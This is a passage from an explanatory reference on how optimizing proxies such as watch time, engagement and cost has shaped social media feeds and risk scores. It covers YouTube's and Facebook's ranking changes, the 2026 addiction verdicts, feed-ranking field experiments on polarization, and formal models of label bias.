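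The company also reports that total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid content. Outsiders can't check either figure. If the 0.5 percent figure is right, the old ranking had failed to maximize watch time as well as serving viewers badly, and part of the fault was in the forecasts rather than the objective.

Sources disagree on whether the surveys replaced watch time or were added to it. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, argues that YouTube still puts engagement above well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. According to Search Engine Journal, a YouTube representative said in 2025 that the system considers satisfaction surveys along with click-through rate and watch time. The answer depends on how much weight each signal gets, and YouTube says its system has no set formula to publish.

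Goodrow addressed the question in a Los Angeles courtroom on February 23, 2026, testifying that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 2012 blog post, in which YouTube told creators that the site now suggested the videos that would increase viewing time. His testimony makes more sense as a statement about purpose, in that the company wanted to provide value and for some years used viewing time as a proxy for it. It leaves open how well that proxy worked.

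### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook's 2018 change is better documented, because the public can compare the company's announcements with what its staff were writing to one another. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would prioritize posts that start conversations, and friends and family over publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected time on the site to fall, but research had suggested that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others.

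The internal documents contain a second reason, which is that staff feared users would eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, 2021) that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were posting less about their own lives. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why". An employee in a training video gave both reasons, saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

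The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's report for CNN, describes how staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. They also studied experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write in response. The weight on a "meaningful" interaction therefore partly reflected how well it got people to post again, and the company was short of posts. The scale for early 2018 was as follows.

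| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Published accounts of the scale differ. Hagey and Horwitz put event replies at 30 points, while CBS News describes a document that puts comments at 15. Facebook revised the formula many times, so the reporters may have read different versions.

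On the scale in the table, four one-sentence comments outscore a hundred likes from equally close people, and an insult scores as much as a condolence. The designers could have learned little about this from their surveys. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or of the comments on them. Facebook's spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on a significant amount of internal and external research, and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. A screenshot in Nieman Lab (2021), which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting, shows that at least one employee asked whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversial posts.

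### What Facebook's staff found afterwards

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, which were the measures the company watched most closely. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, writes that time spent looking at the feed rose. Content from close connections was also more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

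That fall, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the most divisive things his company produced were the ones going viral. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year, so he had an interest in blaming the algorithm. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher wrote that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". Alignment researchers use the same word about AI systems, but the Facebook researcher was using it about the behavior of publishers.

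Political parties adapted too. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers relayed one Polish party's estimate that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. However, the evidence is the parties' own word, and parties that became more negative have an incentive to blame the platform.

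Two later changes come closer to testing the objective claim, because staff altered a weight and observed the results. One concerned "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system predicted people would comment on or share as the posts passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

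The other concerned the "angry" reaction, which had started at five points. By 2019, data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the reaction to 1.5 points and then, in the fall of 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

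If that finding is sound, the weight had made the feed worse without increasing activity. But the published accounts give no effect sizes and don't explain how the data scientists separated the effect of this change from those of others planned for the same weeks, such as ignoring deleted comments and single-character comments. Staff considered how defensible the choice of zero would be in public, as well as the data. In a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, they describe consulting the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

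Facebook also tried to correct the feed without changing the weights, by cutting the scores of posts it judged to be bad. Halving a score pushed most posts far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after the cut. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote.

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the downstream change beyond civic and health content. After meeting Zuckerberg, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier, citing users' well-being, and was now using it as a condition for launching a change meant to improve the feed.

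The company was more flexible when MSI reduced its user numbers. In 2018, staff found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. They wrote that they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook was mixing video back in across 11 countries, although Zuckerberg had said he wanted less passive video watching. These episodes are better evidence of the company's priorities than any single memo, because they show what it did when its stated goal and its usage figures conflicted.

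### Facebook's reply, and how far to trust the documents

Most of this material became public through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and, in redacted form, to Congress. She chose which documents to disclose, and she was a critic of the company. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that she believed Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy". Journalists reporting on the documents also chose which lines to quote.

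Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, defended the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" to make complex questions seem to have a single right answer. He argued that some fixes do more harm than good, and that declining to adopt every proposal is different from ignoring research. Lars Backstrom, the company's vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that people will exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to deal with it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, noted that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

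Clegg is right that employees disagreed. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, found staff arguing in the comments under a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Many of the critical memos came from people whose job was to look for problems, but the memos still show that staff measured the objective's side effects and reported them to executives, who weighed the fixes against engagement. Facebook disputed those events less than the motives the Journal attributed to its leaders.

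The research on teenagers and Instagram, which Facebook owns, is much weaker evidence, although it drew more attention. The best-known line came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. Of these, 22 percent said that Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent that it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Some of the other findings came from focus groups totaling 40 teenagers. Facebook adds in its notes to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the body image questions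 in that study.

Both the company and its critics read too much into these surveys. Raychoudhury wrote that the research "did not measure causal relationships", so it can't show that Instagram harmed girls on one issue or helped them on 11 others. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, by a researcher who thinks social media may well affect mental health, concludes that the slides are no "smoking gun" and that any effects are probably small and sometimes positive. The slides also have little bearing on proxies, because they cover the use of Instagram in general, and a teenager can feel worse after comparing herself with her friends' photographs whatever order they appear in.

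### The 2026 verdicts and the dispute over addiction

These questions reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court identified as K.G.M., had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine. She testified that addiction to the two services led to her depression and body image problems (*Plaintiff testifies about addiction in trial against social media companies*, ABA Journal, 2026). The trial was a bellwether, a test case that lets both sides in a large group of similar lawsuits see how their arguments fare. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before it began.

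Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared the platforms to casinos and addictive drugs. He questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal, recommendations, autoplay, and pay that rose with the share price. Goodrow answered that YouTube didn't want anyone to be addicted to anything, and that a user who kept scrolling was a sign that the recommendations had failed. Jurors heard roughly a month of evidence from addiction experts, therapists, engineers and executives before closing arguments on March 12 (PBS News, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026).

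Later that month, the jury found Meta (as Facebook's parent company is now called) and YouTube negligent. It awarded about $6 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. That same month, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in the state's case over child safety on the company's platforms.

The Los Angeles jury found the companies negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to one person's injury. Jurors in a civil case need only find this more likely than not. They didn't have to decide how often such harm occurs, or to separate the ranking objective from autoplay, notifications and the rest of the design. The verdict therefore lends some support to the harm claim but hardly any to the objective claim. The trial record may be of more lasting value than the verdict, because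 executives had to explain old targets in public with the documents in front of them.

The word "addiction" was contested from the first day. Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told jurors that scientists disagree about social media addiction and that some don't believe it exists. He had a point, since the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases both list gambling disorder but not an addiction to social media. A diagnosis of addiction normally requires that people have lost control over the behavior and continue despite serious harm, so heavy use alone isn't enough. In depressed teenagers, heavy use may also be a symptom of the depression.

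On the other side, gambling disorder is a precedent for addiction without a drug, and people can have a problem that has no official diagnosis. A jury deciding whether a company was careless also isn't bound by a diagnostic manual.

The word matters less to the study of proxies than the trial might suggest. Watch time is a poor measure of value whenever people watch more than they would choose to on reflection, which can happen to someone with no disorder. Goodrow wrote that he himself had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube introduced its surveys because its engineers thought the problem was common. Experiments can measure how much feeds change what people do and feel by comparing users who get different rankings.

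The Los Angeles case was the first of at least nine trials that Judge Carolyn Kuhl's court had planned from thousands of consolidated claims, according to ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*. Other juries may interpret the same documents differently, and appeals courts can overturn their verdicts.

European regulators have taken an approach that depends less on any one user's medical history. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding. A company can examine the evidence and respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes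 a decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Because the recommender is one of the listed features, the case concerns the ranking objective more directly than a personal injury claim does, although the Commission, too, is judging the features together.

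## Field experiments on feeds ranked for engagement

The Los Angeles jury and the European Commission judged whole products, but researchers can study ranking on its own by changing the order of posts for some users and not others. Since 2020 they have done this on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, either with the company's help or with a browser extension that rearranges the page before the user sees it. Their results seem to conflict. Twitter's ranking showed users angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed would have, but turning off Facebook's ranking didn't measurably change users' politics.

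Most of these studies measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers report many of the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people or posts differ. An effect of 0.5 SD would move a person at the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and an effect of 0.03 SD would move them to about the 51st.

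### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm was about to show each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated their roughly twenty tweets in shuffled order.

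The chronological tweets are the baseline because they reflect whom a person chose to follow. If people follow angry accounts, both sets of tweets will be angry. The table shows how much the algorithm's selection differed from that baseline.

| Rating by the reader | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author is angry | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
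| Tweet makes me angry | +0.27 |
| Tweet makes me happy | +0.12 |
| Tweet improves my view of the other side | −0.17 |
| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

One of the researchers' preregistered predictions was wrong. They expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep whatever brings people back. But readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including both happiness and anger.

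The last two rows report tests of engagement as a proxy. Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For politics, then, what people did did not match what they said they wanted.

Milli and her colleagues also built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1, according to whether its reader wanted more like it, and took the ten with the highest scores. Because only the ranking rule changed, this is the closest counterpart in feed research to retraining the hospital model on a different label. The tweets in the new timeline were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's.

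But nearly all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The third timeline also produced no statistically significant improvement over Twitter's in how readers felt about the two sides. A variant that broke ties in favor of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

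This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the third timeline. It could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. The audit measured immediate reactions to single tweets, so finding out whether those reactions have a cumulative effect requires changing the feed for longer.

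### Switching the algorithm off and on

The best-known experiment came before the Twitter audit. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the engagement-ranked feed was better in that respect. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

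A result can be non-significant because the effect is tiny or because it was measured poorly. In a blog post, Tom Cunningham (2023) worked out which effects the 2020 experiments could rule out. The margin of error on affective polarization was about ±0.03 SD, and participants answered the survey about a month and a half into the experiment on average. The same was true of two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that demoted sources sharing the user's politics. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a moderate effect on individual users within a few weeks. Cunningham complained that most of the public discussion had treated them as showing no effect.

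Users who have had an algorithmic feed for years may also react differently from people who are new to one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could study both groups because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Of the 4,965 American users who completed the experiment in the summer of 2023, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The table gives the effects of switching, in SD, relative to users who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

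| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching it off, because that half of the experiment had three times as many people.

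Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among users new to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who then switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts and keep seeing their posts. If this is right, Guess and colleagues began their experiment after most of the effect had happened.

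The explanation isn't certain, because people who chose a chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more interested in hard news than the other users. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control.

What the experiment shows about engagement as an objective is also debatable. A more conservative opinion is not in itself a harm, and X's algorithm may have favored conservative posts for reasons other than how many replies they drew. The researchers note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, though they also cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favored the right before Elon Musk bought the company. Their result is strong evidence that a ranking can change some political opinions, but much weaker evidence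 that ranking for engagement caused the change.

### Reordering posts by their content

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, that kept X's ranking and moved only polarizing political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as polarizing, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

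In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension pushed polarizing posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. Participants who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their controls (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79).

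Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either result would be weak evidence alone. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments with opposite treatments found opposite effects. Oddly, the effects were about the same size, even though one experiment cut exposure by 91 percent and the other raised it by only 23 percent. With intervals this wide, the true effects could easily differ quite a bit in size.

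The posts also changed people's moods. When asked while scrolling, participants who saw fewer polarizing posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. The difference in emotions was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. The researchers compare the shift in warmth to about three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States. This comparison is a useful guide to the size of the shift, but the national change has lasted, and the researchers surveyed participants only a day after the experiment ended.

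The experiment doesn't establish that engagement ranking puts polarizing posts in the feed. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts drew no more than other political posts. Removing the polarizing posts made no significant difference to time on the site, reposts or likes. The Twitter audit is better evidence on this question because it compared the platform's ranked feed with an unranked one.

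Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test with 9,386 people, who used altered or ordinary feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared five rankings with the platforms' own:

- Two promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage.
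- One replaced political posts with posts that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

Across the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Polarization was one of ten preregistered outcomes, and the change was significant only at the 5 percent level. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at that level would still produce at least one false positive about 40 percent of the time. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings were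 in the same direction, as were those of Piccardi and colleagues.

The new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X is surprising, because no outsider's ranking should have raised active time if X had already found the ranking that held people longest. Facebook's leaders had refused to launch changes with a "material tradeoff" in engagement, but these results suggest that the tradeoff can be small or absent. The results come only from desktop browsers, though, and most people use social media on their phones.

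Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on a four-question index. Most of the drop came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that news is often unpleasant, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, or that the new posts replaced ones people valued.

### YouTube and radicalization

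The best-known accusation against recommender systems is that YouTube leads viewers with ordinary tastes step by step to extremist channels, down what critics call a "rabbit hole". Chaslot's argument about watch time and conspiracy theories is similar. Later research gave the rabbit-hole claim little support. Summarizing that work, Milli and colleagues write that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, which suggests that they were looking for such material. In one of these studies, published in Science Advances in 2023, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues described the people who arrive that way as "resentful users". Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies that found little evidence on YouTube of filter bubbles, meaning recommendations that narrow toward what a person already believes.

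Most experiments on the effects of such recommendations have been short. Liu and colleagues reported in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2025 that brief exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues class this as a simulated-platform study, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that personalization and a reward for engagement together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content in a controlled experiment, but this experiment didn't use a live feed either.

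The subscription finding is weaker than it looks, because an earlier recommendation may have led people to the channels they subscribed to. On X, the algorithm demonstrably changed whom people followed, and a researcher who later saw only the list of followed accounts would have attributed it to free choice. The timing of the studies also matters, because YouTube now demotes "borderline" videos and an audit of the current system cannot test Chaslot's claim about the older one.

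Even good experiments could miss a rare effect. If recommendations radicalized one user in 10,000, an experiment with 5,000 people would probably not include a single case, while a site with a billion users would have 100,000. Nothing suggests that this is the true rate, but the example shows that an average effect of zero in an experiment doesn't rule out harm to many people. There is little evidence that YouTube routinely turns ordinary viewers into extremists. It is still unclear whether it helps people who already lean that way go further.

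### Why the results differ

The results of the reranking experiment on X can be reconciled with those of Guess and colleagues, although a commentator for Science Media Centre Spain wrote that the experiment "directly challenges" them. Moving to a chronological feed gave Facebook users less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset one another. In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues removed only the posts they expected to do harm. They also recruited people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics, which made up 32 percent of what participants saw before the treatment. According to Cunningham, politics made up 14 percent of what the 2020 control group saw on Facebook and 5 percent on Instagram.

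Differences in precision explain part of the remaining disagreement. Stray and colleagues detected an effect of 0.027 SD, which is within the 0.03 SD margin of the Meta experiments, so those experiments could have missed an effect of that size. Judging by their published P values, Gauthier and colleagues had roughly the same margin on polarization. A study that reports an effect and one that reports none may therefore both be consistent with the same small effect.

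A reader's anger at a tweet can change in seconds, but opinions about current events take longer to change, and party loyalty may hardly change in a few weeks. This is one reason why X's algorithm could affect views on Ukraine but not partisanship. Researchers also use the word "polarization" for different things. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month in 2018 and reported a drop of 0.16 SD in political polarization. Cunningham points out that about half of that drop came from a question on how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would naturally change the answer to that question. The experiment found no significant effect on the two questions about feelings toward the parties, although later papers cite it as evidence that Facebook polarizes.

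Participants in these studies also select themselves, by agreeing to be paid and often to install software that monitors what they read. In the Stray experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between groups, so the comparison between groups should be sound. But the participants may not resemble users who never volunteer.

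None of these experiments measures how ranking changes what people post. If BuzzFeed and the Polish parties changed what they published because Facebook rewarded comments, every Facebook user saw the results, whether or not a researcher had moved that user to another feed. Comparing users who were moved with those who weren't can't detect an effect common to both groups, and this is the largest such effect. The Twitter audit has the same limitation, because people who had spent years learning what earns replies also wrote the tweets in the chronological timeline.

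A platform could measure the effect on creators only by changing the ranking for a whole country or another community that mostly reads its own posts. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if everyone had them, because politicians and journalists would adapt. That is plausible, but people would also learn to imitate whatever the new classifiers reward.

### Which harms have good support

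The best-supported finding is that Twitter's ranking for engagement favored angry, partisan and hostile posts over what people would have seen from the accounts they followed. Paul Bouchaud and colleagues audited Twitter separately and also found that its algorithm amplified emotional content. There is good evidence that such posts make readers angrier as they read, and fair evidence that removing them slightly reduces hostility between the parties.

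The experiments can't settle the dispute over whether engagement ranking is a major cause of political division. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments measured, because they changed individual users' feeds but not their friends' feeds, and lasted weeks rather than years. The experiments could have missed an effect of 0.03 SD, and multiplying that by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over four decades, with roughly half of the rise coming before social media, so an effect near the top of that range could account for all of the rise since.

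Cunningham still doubts that it does, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Polarization has not risen consistently in other countries with social media. Americans also get much of their partisan news from cable television and talk radio. This evidence is about social media as a whole, and ranking can account for only part of social media's effects.

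The claim that ranking harms users' mental health has the least experimental support. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on well-being, and the anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured was short-lived. But all these experiments compared one feed with another, so they provide little evidence about the effect of using social media at all. Several recruited only adults, and none was designed to measure compulsive use, so they neither support nor undermine the claims of a plaintiff who started using YouTube at six.

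### Whether stated preference measures value

If clicks and replies are a poor guide to what people value, platforms can ask them instead. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people choose, from stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), whose survey found X's feed at odds with its users' values, provide further evidence that the two diverge in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Stanford University (2026), they found that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. A feed that counts angry replies as interest will therefore show users more of the kind of content that provoked them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats, for reasons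 that remain unclear.

A gap between people's behavior and their answers doesn't prove that the answers are right. People may claim better taste than they have, and they can easily ask for serious news they will never read. None of these studies gave people the feed they asked for and checked weeks later whether they were glad of it, so the case for stated preference rests mainly on the reasonable assumption that people know more about their own interests when they stop to think.

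The wording of the question also matters. "Do you want tweets like this?" measures taste, a survey of personal values measures principles, and a survey about the past two weeks measures experience. A feed built on one of these may do badly on another. All three leave out everyone except the user. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, the readers still saw attacks on their opponents but no longer saw many of the tweets their opponents had written. Those readers may have meant what they said, in which case the ranking gave them what they wanted and the harm fell on other people.

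Stated preference is therefore another proxy. It is probably better than engagement for finding out what a user would endorse on reflection, but it is of little use for judging what a feed does to a society. The two aims can conflict, as they did in the Stray experiment. Of the five rankings, the one that added news reduced polarization the most, by 0.044 SD, but it also produced one of the clearest declines in users' reported experience, 0.068 SD. A platform that relied on users' reports would have dropped that ranking even though it reduced hostility between the parties.

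## Formal models of what goes wrong when a proxy is optimized

Researchers use formal models to study cases that nobody has tested or tracked in the field, such as a recommender far stronger than today's or a city where an algorithm directs police patrols for decades. They specify the goal, the proxy and the method of optimization, then work out the result. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so a model reveals little about a feed or police force that doesn't fit them. But a model can isolate the effect of the objective better than most audits can, because the researchers know the true outcome.

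### Ranking patients by cost when need is equal

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 patients have the same illnesses. In each group, 100 patients have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to ten. Treating a condition costs $1,000 a year. Group A gets all the care it needs, but group B lives far from the clinic and gets only four-fifths of what it needs. A patient with ten conditions therefore costs $10,000 in group A and $8,000 in group B. Nobody's health or spending changes from year to year. A care program has 400 places.

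If the hospital ranks patients by need, everyone with nine or ten conditions gets in, 200 from each group. If it ranks them by a perfect forecast of cost, group A gets 300 places and group B gets 100. The last patient admitted from each group costs $8,000, but the one from group A has eight conditions and the one from group B has ten. More data wouldn't help, because the forecast is already perfect.

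Now suppose the hospital has poorer data and knows only whether each patient cost at least $5,000 last year. That is true of 600 patients in group A and 400 in group B, and the hospital fills its places by lottery from these 1,000 people. Its analysts then notice that the forecast is too high for group B, whose patients in this band cost $6,800 on average, compared with $7,500 for group A. They fit a separate forecast for each group, so that each matches its group's average cost. Group A's forecast is now higher, so every place goes to group A.

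| Ranking | Places for A | Places for B | Conditions among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough forecast of cost | 240 | 160 | 3,160 |
| Rough forecast, fitted separately for each group | 400 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Perfect forecast of cost | 300 | 100 | 3,700 |
| Need | 200 | 200 | 3,800 |

The cost forecasts become steadily more accurate from the first row to the third, but group B doesn't get its 200 places under any of them. The rough forecast comes closest, but only because its error about group B's bills happens to offset some of the bias in the label.

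Under the general definition in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024), a proxy is biased if even the best possible forecast of it, based on everything known about a person, including their group, isn't calibrated for the true outcome.

Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that trying to make a model fair with respect to a biased proxy, such as by fitting each group separately, can make it unfair with respect to the true outcome. The table's second row shows an example.

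Their definition depends on an outcome that nobody has recorded, so they consider what can be inferred from a second proxy. If groups differ on the second proxy only because they differ on the true outcome, then a gap in that proxy at equal scores implies a gap in the true outcome. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because noise in the proxy can hide a real difference. The hospital audit relied on this reasoning when it compared patients' chronic conditions at equal scores.

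### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Engineers usually give a model every piece of data they have, expecting it to ignore whatever doesn't help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can backfire when the label is a proxy. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the feature under consideration. Their theorem compares the mean squared error in predicting Y with and without Z:

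error with Z − error without Z = G − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

Here Ŷ is the prediction of the proxy from both X and Z, and G, which can't be negative, is the amount by which Z improves predictions of the proxy. If the covariance is zero or negative, meaning that among people with the same X a higher prediction doesn't go with a higher true outcome, adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse or leaves them unchanged. If Z is a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, engineers should leave it out when, among people with the same X, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

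Arrests show how the signs can differ. In the city from the start of this reference, police arrest half of offenders in the north and a fifth in the south, so three past arrests suggest about six offenses by a northerner and fifteen by a southerner. If people keep behaving as they have, the southerner is more likely to offend again. But the northerner is more exposed to police, and a short arrest record only partly reflects that exposure, so adding the district to the model raises the northerner's predicted risk of arrest. This improves the model's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

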